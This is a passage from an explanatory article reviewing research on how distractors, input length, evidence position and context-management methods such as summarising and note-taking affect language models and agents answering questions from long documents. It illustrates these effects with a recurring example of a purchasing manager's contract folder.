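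The same experiment also measured the effect of length without distractors. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B lost 2 points on Natural Questions when all the added text was repeated filler (89.0% to 87.0%) and 20.5 points when it was all hard distractors (82.5% to 62.0%). Ordinary unrelated text can lower scores more than repeated filler, at least for a weak model. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78.5% to 44.5% when the added text was random Wikipedia passages.

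An agent could try to remove distractors before it answers. Gao and colleagues tested this by cutting two inputs from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. They removed hard distractors from an input that began with 80% hard distractors, and random passages from one that began with 80% random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both, so most of the benefit came from having less text. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when just 3% of the remaining text was hard. Deleting half of the other suppliers' contracts from the manager's folder would help, but deleting the same amount of unrelated paperwork might help about as much. The manager would do better to search only the right supplier's files.

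### Wording and document order in *Context Rot*

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised the idea that models become less reliable as their input grows. Chroma develops retrieval technology, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but it released its experiment code. Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They varied the input length (eight lengths) and the position of the relevant passage, or "needle" (eleven positions), while keeping the question the same.

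Chroma's first experiment varied how closely the needle's wording resembled the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured the similarity with embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning. In short inputs, the models did well even on needles with low similarity. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the more similar ones. The same effect had appeared in NoLiMa, but many of its questions also required outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in, whereas Chroma's did not.

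In terms of the one-head case, a clause worded differently from the question starts with a smaller advantage, which can be enough in a short input but too small in a long one. However, Chroma did not examine the models' internals and offers no explanation of its own.

In the distractor experiment, models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate. One distractor gave advice from a professor instead, and another gave a classmate's advice that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. For the purchasing manager, a wrong notice period is probably worse than no answer, but an accuracy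 score counts both errors equally.

A third experiment compared coherent essays with the same sentences in random order. On average, the models did better with the shuffled text, even though a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. The difference was slight, according to hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), which summarises a talk by Hong, and nobody has yet given a well-tested reason for it. The result suggests that tests padded with random sentences could slightly overstate how well a model will find a clause in real documents.

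Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Failure to find the evidence may not explain the whole gap, since a model can also lose accuracy after finding it.

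### Whether models still miss the middle

The best-known claim about long inputs, that models overlook what is in the middle, comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Nelson Liu and colleagues. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), they used two tasks, answering a question from several documents and looking up a value in a list of pairs, and varied the position of the relevant item. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models all did best when it was at the beginning or end, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the right document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points.

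Part of the bias toward the start and end of an input may come from the way models are built, because no token can draw on later ones. Imagine an untrained model that weighs all the tokens it can read equally, with an input of four tokens. After one layer, the last token draws 25% of its information from each of the four. After two layers, it draws 52% from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from itself, because the first token has already contributed to all the others. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the general result for deep models. The start of the input gains from this repeated averaging, and the last token gains from the residual connection, which adds a token's earlier numbers back in at each layer. The middle has neither advantage. This result applies to models before training, and the paper does not argue that training can't overcome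 the bias.

In trained models, many attention heads also favour the start of the input by putting spare attention on the first few tokens, even when these carry no useful information. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists them among the proposed causes of the U-shape, alongside a more general tendency to favour both ends of the input.

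Researchers can change the U-shape by adjusting a model's attention. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), increasing the attention that Qwen3 models gave to the middle passages raised accuracy there so much that the curve turned upside down. A milder setting flattened the curve with little loss at the ends. Applying the same boost to every passage sometimes deepened the dip slightly. So attention controls the dip in these models, but the experiment doesn't show whether the bias came from their architecture or their training.

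The dip in the middle is small in recent large models. Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design with 20 documents per question, placing the one document that contained the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, though it was flatter for DeepSeek models when they reasoned at length before answering.

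Even these gaps may overstate the bias. Each position had 500 questions, so 2.1 points is about ten questions, and even without any bias, chance would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of five results. The gaps were sometimes larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic and 9.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish.

Twenty documents is a short input by current standards, but Chroma also found no notable effect of position in needle tests that went up to each model's maximum length. Position did affect results in another Chroma task, where models had to copy a long series of repeated words containing one odd word. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came early. *Lost at the End* (2026) also reports a bias towards the start, in models that answer questions about images using retrieved text, and cites earlier work in which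 the direction of the bias varied between model families.

For a simple question in English, a current large model is unlikely to miss a clause just because it is in the middle of the folder. The common advice to move important documents to the start or end will probably help little. A clause deep in the folder is harder to find when dozens of similar clauses surround it. Li and colleagues used random documents as distractors, and Chroma used at most four distractors written for the test, so neither result shows whether position matters more in that case.

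## Using evidence that has been found

An agent can quote the right clause and still get the answer wrong. Suppose the purchasing manager wants to leave the contract on 31 December and asks for the last day to give notice. The agent quotes the 90-day clause word for word and then replies "1 November", which is only 60 days before 31 December. The correct date is 2 October. A better search would not have helped, because the agent already had the clause.

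Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. In a short problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. The model correctly answers 146. When 25,000 spaces separate the facts from the question, the model works out that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it answers that x3 cannot be found because x2 has no known value.

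To separate this kind of error from a failure to find, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs each question with no documents, with the full input, with passages chosen by a search, and with the evidence alone. The comparison gives the share of the evidence's benefit that survives in the long input:

recovered share = (full input − no documents) ÷ (evidence alone − no documents)

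If an agent scores 10% with no documents, 90% with the clause alone and 70% with the whole folder, it recovers 75% of the benefit of having the clause. The remaining 25% can include both failures to find the clause and failures to use it, so Xia also checks which passages the agent cites. An agent that cites the right passage but answers wrongly has probably failed to use it.

### Accurate recitation, wrong answers

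Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence first, the question last, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham in between. There were four tasks:

- VarSum: add up three of 50 listed variables
- GSM8K: solve a school maths problem, with worked steps included in the evidence
- MMLU: answer an exam question with four options
- HumanEval: write a short program from its description

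To check retrieval, the researchers asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to copy out the evidence and the question. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. These were separate runs, and the models did not recite anything when they solved the problems.

Three further conditions changed the padding. The first replaced the essays with whitespace. The second masked the padding so the model could not attend to it, but kept the position numbers, so the evidence and the question stayed just as far apart. The third put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question.

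The table shows the percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked | Evidence next to question | Exact recitation with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 83.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 | 89.0% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 97.0% |
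| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 99.0% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 84.6% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 68.5% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 91.0% |

The first column comes from the essay runs. The losses in the other conditions are relative to each condition's own score without padding, and those scores differed by up to 6.4 points.

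Most strikingly, Mistral copied the evidence exactly in 99% of VarSum cases but solved only 2% of the problems. On MMLU, Llama recited the evidence equally well with and without the essays, but its accuracy fell to 39% with them. "Perfect retrieval" doesn't describe some of the other results well. Mistral's recitation on MMLU fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did, so failure to find the evidence could explain the whole loss in accuracy.

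Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only whitespace as padding. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost at most 3.9 on the others. The Claude results are hard to trust. Claude's MMLU score fell 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses were probably refusals or in the wrong format. Its VarSum and HumanEval figures are also identical, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not check recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, and they ran every experiment only once.

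### Does length alone do the damage?

Du and colleagues conclude that the length of the input lowers performance by itself. Their argument needs three premises:

1. A model that can recite the evidence has also found it when it solves the problem.
2. Whitespace barely distracts a model and masked tokens cannot distract it, so any remaining loss comes from length.
3. Putting the evidence next to the question rules out distance as the cause.

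A model may find evidence more easily when reciting it than when using it to solve a problem. When a model recites a passage, it looks up one token at a time, and the words it has just copied help it find the next one. The MMLU prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the model had to draw on the whole problem in a single step. Accurate recitation shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but some of the lost accuracy could still come from failing to retrieve all of it when answering.

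The premise about whitespace and masking is the weakest. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared kinds of padding on MMLU with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model scored 59.1% with no padding. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% when the padding was neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% when the padding was whitespace. Whitespace lowered the score far more than text did, but thousands of spaces in a row are very unusual input.

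Liu also hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. The same small model found the code in 96% to 99% of cases with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. If masking measured only the effect of length, accuracy could not be lower with the filler masked than with it visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, because such gaps never occur in training. In two other models, masking did reproduce the losses on MMLU, at 11 to 18 points, but Liu had no comparison with visible text beyond 4,096 tokens. The experiment therefore casts doubt on masking as a test of length, but does not show that length is harmless for reasoning.

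In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) propose how a gap between tokens could do harm. With rotary position embeddings, distance affects how strongly a token attracts attention. An attention head that picks out countries might favour "France" over "chair" at one distance and do the reverse at another. Their theory covers only a single head, but they raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 25 points by adjusting the fast-rotating parts of the position signal.

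A gap or reversal of this kind doesn't easily explain the losses of 7 to 20 points when the evidence was next to the question, because the distance between them didn't change. But the padding in that condition was whitespace rather than ordinary text. None of the 2025 conditions avoids both problems. A fairer test would put ordinary text in front of a complete problem.

### The effect in newer models

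In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before a self-contained problem. They used 400 olympiad maths problems and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after the plays | Change in reasoning tokens on maths | Science, alone | Science, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
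| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

Most of these losses are much smaller than those of the 2025 open models, though gpt-oss-120b lost over 20 points on science. Gemini's 2.5-point loss on maths could be due to chance. In the two models whose results the researchers broke down by difficulty, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

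All five models also reasoned less, mostly because they did less checking. In a closer study of Qwen3-32B on easier maths problems, the plays shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue. Given identical reasoning up to that point, it stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. An agent that checks less could easily miss that 1 November is only 60 days before the end of the year.

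Length is only part of the cause. Adding just a few hundred unrelated tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer padding shortened it by about half. A prompt demanding maximum effort did not restore the missing reasoning. It recovered about 3 points of accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B and 4 for Gemma, but gpt-oss-120b lost another 2 points.

Stronger models seem to lose even less accuracy to irrelevant text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested models on questions about people's movements, with the relevant facts scattered through novels, and then removed about three quarters of the text while keeping all the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 32.5% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5% to 73.3%) and GPT-5.5 (93.3% to 95.0%) barely changed. These inputs had at most 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of them had no filler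 to remove. On GraphWalks, with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, removing irrelevant links changed the scores of the two strongest models by about 4 points in opposite directions, which is well within chance for 50 samples.

Results on real documents are similar. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models 270 questions about reports, papers and other long documents. Adding four unrelated documents lowered scores by 1.5 points for GPT-5 mini, 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 for Grok 4.3. Adding four documents on the same topic lowered scores by 5.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 6.2 for Grok, but only 0.7 for Gemini. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) also found that, when context length was held fixed, replacing the closest competing passages with less similar ones helped models recover the answer.

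Longer contexts may impair deduction more than they impair answering simple questions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied context length and the number of proof steps independently, and increasing either one lowered accuracy by a comparable amount.

The 2025 claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Ordinary padding usually lowers recent models' scores by a few points on hard reasoning problems and by very little on simple questions about documents. The collapses on VarSum and HumanEval are better evidence about small models and strange padding than about how a current agent would handle a folder of contracts.

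### Reciting the evidence before answering

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two prompts. The first contains the whole input and asks the model to copy the relevant passages word for word. The second contains only those passages and the question. The manager's agent would copy the notice clause and then work out the date from a few hundred tokens.

With 26,250 tokens of essays added as padding, the method raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained much less on two question-answering tasks from RULER. Its largest gain was from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens it gained 2.2 points on one task and nothing on the other. Shortening the input can't be the only reason the method works, because Mistral gained 5.6 points even without padding.

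Still, removing the long context seems to help. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that models had written after reading the plays and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma reached 68.3% with the plays still in the context and 71.8% without them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference was under a point. Copying text within the long context is no substitute for removing it, since reasoning models already copy a lot. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in a model's reasoning that came straight from the prompt. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, this share rose from 41.5% at 8,000 tokens to 70.8% at 64,000.

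The remedy backfires when the model recites the wrong passage. If the agent copies the 60-day clause from the old contract, the second prompt does not contain the current clause, and even flawless reasoning will produce the wrong date. The same happens if it copies a planted falsehood, or copies the right clause but omits the definition of "days" as working days. Du and colleagues had this problem with open models on RULER, where failed recitation pushed scores below those for answering directly, and the paper leaves the scores out.

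If a wrong recitation always leads to a wrong answer, the remedy helps only when

share of correct recitations > accuracy from the long input ÷ accuracy from the right passage alone

If we take Mistral's 76.2% without padding as its accuracy from the right passage, the threshold is 35.5 ÷ 76.2, or 47%. For a stronger model that scores 85% on the full folder and 90% on the clause alone, the threshold is 94%. The better a model handles long inputs, the more reliable its recitation must be for the extra step to improve accuracy.

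Models can also miscopy the right passage. *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that, after reasoning, models often invented the value they were supposed to copy, even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the words leading up to the value. The proposed fix restricts the model's output during recitation to text from the context. This would prevent an agent reviewing contracts from inventing a clause, but the agent could still copy a clause from the wrong contract.

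### Facts spread unevenly through the input

An answer may depend on several facts, which are rarely spaced evenly in a document. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to various lengths and inserted invented facts that a model could not know from training. They asked 30 questions about each text, covering stated facts, inferences from them, and details that the text did not contain.

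One experiment filled each model's context window and placed ten facts in it according to nine statistical patterns. The table gives accuracy on stated facts, then on inferences, for four of them.

| Where the facts were | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 90%, 100% | 100%, 90% | 30%, 0% | 100%, 80% |
| Mostly near the two ends | 80%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 40%, 20% | 90%, 80% |
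| Mostly near the middle | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 80% |
| Tightly packed in the middle | 80%, 70% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 20% | 100%, 80% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the failures "distributional collapse" and blame the scattering of evidence. GPT-5 mini's results suggest the opposite, because it did very well when the facts were evenly spread and scored zero when they were packed together. But the zero may reflect a single error, because the model answered all 30 questions in one response. In that run it also scored 100% on recognising missing details, and replying "not mentioned" to every question would produce exactly those scores. The paper's significance test treats the ten questions as independent, which they would not be if the model had done this.

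Their larger, more informative experiment put the facts in one paragraph and placed that paragraph at ten positions in texts of ten lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 78.7% on stated facts and 58.5% on inferences, so it seems to have often found the facts without drawing the right conclusion. Both scores were about 10 points lower with a full context window. The 20-point gap between them did not widen, which suggests that the additional errors in the longest texts came largely from failing to find the facts.

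### Answers withheld despite the evidence

A model can also have the evidence but decline to answer, which is wrongful abstention. In the contract example, the agent would report that the folder does not state a notice period. The model in Du and colleagues' x3 problem made the same mistake when it asked for a value it had just worked out.

When developers try to prevent invented answers, they can make models wrongly abstain more often. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili repeated their tests with a stricter prompt. It told models to reply that the text did not mention the information if the text neither stated nor implied it. It also told them not to make assumptions or infer anything beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up."

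With a full context window, the strict prompt raised GPT-5 mini's score on missing details from 73% to 90%, but its accuracy fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences. The prompt's ban on going beyond the text might explain some of the drop on inferences, but it can't explain the drop on facts that the text stated. Accuracy on stated facts fell by only 6 points on average across all lengths, so the prompt did the most harm in the longest texts.

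The other three models lost at most 2 points on stated facts or inferences when the context window was full. DeepSeek V3.2 improved at recognising missing details, from 84% to about 87%. The paper calls the loss of accuracy a "safety tax", but only one of the four models lost much accuracy.

A high score for avoiding invented answers can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question gets 100%. With a full context window, the strict prompt raised GPT-5 mini's score by 17 points on questions without an answer in the text and lowered it by 17 points on questions about stated facts. If inventing an answer and withholding one are equally harmful, the prompt is worthwhile only when more than half of the questions have no answer in the documents. If inventing an answer is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to a quarter. Nearly every supplier contract has a notice clause, so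 the strict prompt would probably do more harm than good for the manager's question.

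## Evidence gathered over many steps

A long document is complete before the model starts reading, but an agent builds up its context as it works. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent opens the files in the contracts folder one at a time. It starts with the old contract, notes a 60-day notice period, and works out that the last day to give notice is 1 November. Fifteen files later, it opens the current contract, which requires 90 days' notice. The agent now has to replace both the notice period and the deadline it calculated, but its earlier conclusions remain in its context, in its own words.

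*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines searches by Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Tool results made up over 85% of the text by the end of a search, but at the start of a reasoning step they received 25.6% of the attention, while the agent's earlier reasoning received 53.7%.

Relying on earlier reasoning is a problem when that reasoning is wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that adopt an assumption early and reuse it for many steps without checking it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household ignored new feedback. The feedback moved their beliefs slightly towards the truth, but on average the beliefs stayed wrong. The researchers selected only such cases, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

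### The same task in a larger environment

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) enlarged the environment around each of 15 office tasks without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent has to collect final exam details from a course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator enlarges this environment by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. Length is the total number of tokens in the tool results an agent would need to read. Each task had five versions at each length, which gave 75 runs per model at each length. A script checked whether the final result was exactly right.

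| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of these losses occurred because the software cut the oldest text when a run outgrew the context window. Claude's runs at the 128,000-token length averaged 433,000 tokens. But GPT-5.2's runs at that length averaged only 141,000 tokens, well within its window, and its accuracy still fell by 33 points.

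The agents failed both to find evidence and to use it. One agent, asked to list all the products that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, so they read a smaller share of larger environments. In 128,000-token environments, Gemini's runs averaged 101,000 tokens, including its own writing, so it probably left much of the environment unread.

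As the context in this test gets longer, the number of courses also grows, so the agent has more exams to enter. A single mistake fails the whole task, as with the question about all sixteen suppliers.

Newer systems score much higher. *Context as an Environment* (2026) lists 49.3% at 256,000 tokens for MiniMax M3, compared with the 5.3% that Zeng and colleagues measured for the earlier MiniMax M2.1. Scroll, a system in which the model manages its context by writing code, scored 89.3% at 128,000 tokens and 86.7% at 256,000 with Qwen3.8-Max. These results don't separate Scroll's contribution from the newer model's, but they show that scores need not collapse in a larger environment.

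### The same length with a different layout

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the total length roughly constant and varied how the text was divided into steps. The text came from logs of a guessing game in which simple software searched for a hidden Pokémon and got feedback on each guess. The models then answered questions about the finished logs.

In one layout, the search tool returned only the candidates that matched every requested attribute. These results were short, so it took hundreds of turns to fill the context. In the other layout, the tool returned a full list for each attribute, so the context filled with long blocks of data in fewer turns. An agent's context resembles the first layout if it opens contracts one by one, and the second if it exports the whole contracts database in a single call.

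The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy at 128,000 tokens. The third column is the amount of text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer.

| Layout | Subject of the question | Text needed for one answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many short turns | Feedback from the game | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Many short turns | Search results | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Few long turns | Feedback from the game | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
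| Few long turns | Search results | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25.3% to 68.2% at the same total length. Long turns helped with questions about feedback because the model had fewer turns to track and could skip the lists, but they hurt on questions about search results because the model had to find the evidence in those lists.

Fang and colleagues attribute the results to the amount of text needed for one answer, and accuracy does fall as that amount rises. But the table has only four averages from one model, and questions about search results may be harder for other reasons. Comparing the two layouts for the same type of question is safer, and there the difference was 21 points for feedback and 11 points for search results.

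Scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, although Grok 4.1 kept its average above 50 up to two million. Background knowledge helped too. GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter logs when it had to identify the hidden item from all the clues, but nearly every model scored close to zero once abstract codes replaced the Pokémon names and attributes.

### When a later fact overturns an earlier one

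If the 60-day notice period is wrong, the agent that noted it has to work out which of its other conclusions depended on it. The 1 November deadline did, but the address for sending notices may still be right if another document confirms it. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tested this kind of revision with 24 fictional criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In some questions, a piece of evidence, such as a contaminated sample, turns out to be invalid, and the model has to decide which conclusions no longer hold and which have independent support. Software generated the facts and the links between them before a language model turned them into prose, so the correct answers were known in advance.

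Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, answered 22.4% of all questions correctly with the whole case file in its context. When Arya replaced the prose with a structured record of the same facts and their dependencies, the best accuracy rose to 54.6% overall, and from 18.2% to 81.8% on questions about invalidated evidence.

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 20.3% with the prose case file to 53.7% with the structured record, even though it used more tokens per question with the record (about 78,600, compared with 64,600). The record states links that the model would otherwise have to infer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting. It does show that these models had much more trouble working out the dependencies than reading that many tokens.

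Systems that searched the file for relevant passages usually answered incorrectly even when they retrieved all the evidence. They answered 20.6% of questions correctly in that case and 1.3% when they missed some evidence. Memory systems, which store extracted information outside the context, did best on questions involving invalidated evidence. Supermemory, for example, scored 0.708 on these questions, while the best model given the full file scored 0.361. These scores include partial credit and penalties, so they are not accuracy rates. Supermemory did worse than the best full-file model on every other type of question.

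Some of the difficulty comes from the questions. Reviewers found 13.2% of a sample of questions ambiguous, especially those about invalidated evidence and hypothetical changes. People who received only the relevant evidence answered 63.0% correctly. The case files were also fixed documents of similar length, so the test can't show whether revision gets harder as the context grows, or whether agents stick to conclusions they wrote themselves.

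### Searches that end without a conclusion

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models searching for answers to difficult research questions. Many runs ended with the agent giving up or giving a wrong answer despite unresolved doubts in its reasoning. On the web research test BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5-397B's ended this way, often long before the context window was full. Such endings were common among failed runs even on questions the same model usually answered correctly, which suggests that the agents often stopped too early.

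To find out why, the researchers used a language model to label each step as progress or a failed attempt. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with a larger share of failed steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. Among runs with a similar share of failed steps, longer ones were generally more likely to end that way. Both length and accumulated failure may therefore matter. However, difficult questions tend to produce longer runs and more failed steps, and this comparison mixed runs on different questions.

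Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely lowered its rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp, from 58.2% to 57.8%. Replacing the agent's history with a summary whenever the history reached 32,000 tokens lowered the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. But the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, so much of the improvement probably came from searching for longer. With the summaries, 41.6% of its runs ended without any answer.

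A very short context brought little further benefit. With Qwen3.5-397B, accuracy was 46.6% with summarising at 32,000 tokens and 45.0% at 64,000, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The share of runs without an answer was 38.0% at 32,000 tokens and 16.0% at 64,000.

An agent's uncertainty can also be used to improve accuracy. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times and discarded the runs in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain answer. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and how they chose among the remaining answers.

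### What an agent can lose when its context is shortened

Context management is the general term for removing, masking or summarising parts of a trajectory. Each method could cost the manager's agent something different.

| Method | How it works | What the agent could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Masking old results | Software keeps the latest tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The agent's reasoning and tool calls stay. | The wording of the notice clause, if the agent wrote down only "90 days" |
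| Summarising | At a set length, a model writes a summary that replaces the history. | The source of a conclusion, or the doubt attached to it |
| Restarting from notes | The agent saves notes as it works, then continues in a fresh context that contains the task and the notes. | Any fact that seemed unimportant when it wrote the notes |
| External evidence store | The agent saves statements with links to their sources, and marks a statement as outdated when it finds a correction. | Evidence it never saved, or the need to update a conclusion |

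Summaries are risky because they are often the only record the agent has left. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that each summary builds on the previous one, so a fact that is dropped can't return unless the agent finds it again. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that a summary can keep a conclusion but drop the evidence needed to revise it. For example, a summary might include the 1 November deadline without mentioning the old contract. When the agent later opened the current contract, it would have no sign that the deadline was wrong. Summaries can also drop the user's rules.

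*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how compressing an agent's history affects its success on 200 tasks that it had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run partway through, had one of 12 models compress the history to about 10% of its length, and let the original agent continue. The average success rate was 56.7%, and the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%. Some summaries left out information, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. Others presented a tentative finding as fact, so the agent stopped too soon. The agent was allowed no more actions than the original run had used, which may explain some of the failures.

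The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web searches, the success rate was 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, because more of the work was already in the code files. With no history or summary, the programming agent still finished 58% to 72% of the tasks from the saved files.

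*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in long software and research projects. Summarising at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early summaries on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. An agent reading contracts is more like one searching the web, since its findings exist only in its context unless it writes them down.

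A tool for saving notes had mixed results in LOCA-bench. At 128,000 tokens, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 38.7% to 44.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 30.7%, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%. With 75 runs per condition, these differences could be due to chance. Letting models write code that called the tools and returned only the final output raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points for all four models tested. The code keeps long results out of the context, but the agent never sees anything the code leaves out.

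Huang and colleagues built an external evidence store into LongHarness, their software for searching large document collections. The manager's agent would use it like this:

1. It reads the old contract and saves "notice period: 60 days" with a link to the clause.
2. In a separate list, it records the conclusion "deadline: 1 November" and any open questions, such as whether a newer contract exists.
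3. The open questions guide its next search, which finds the current contract.
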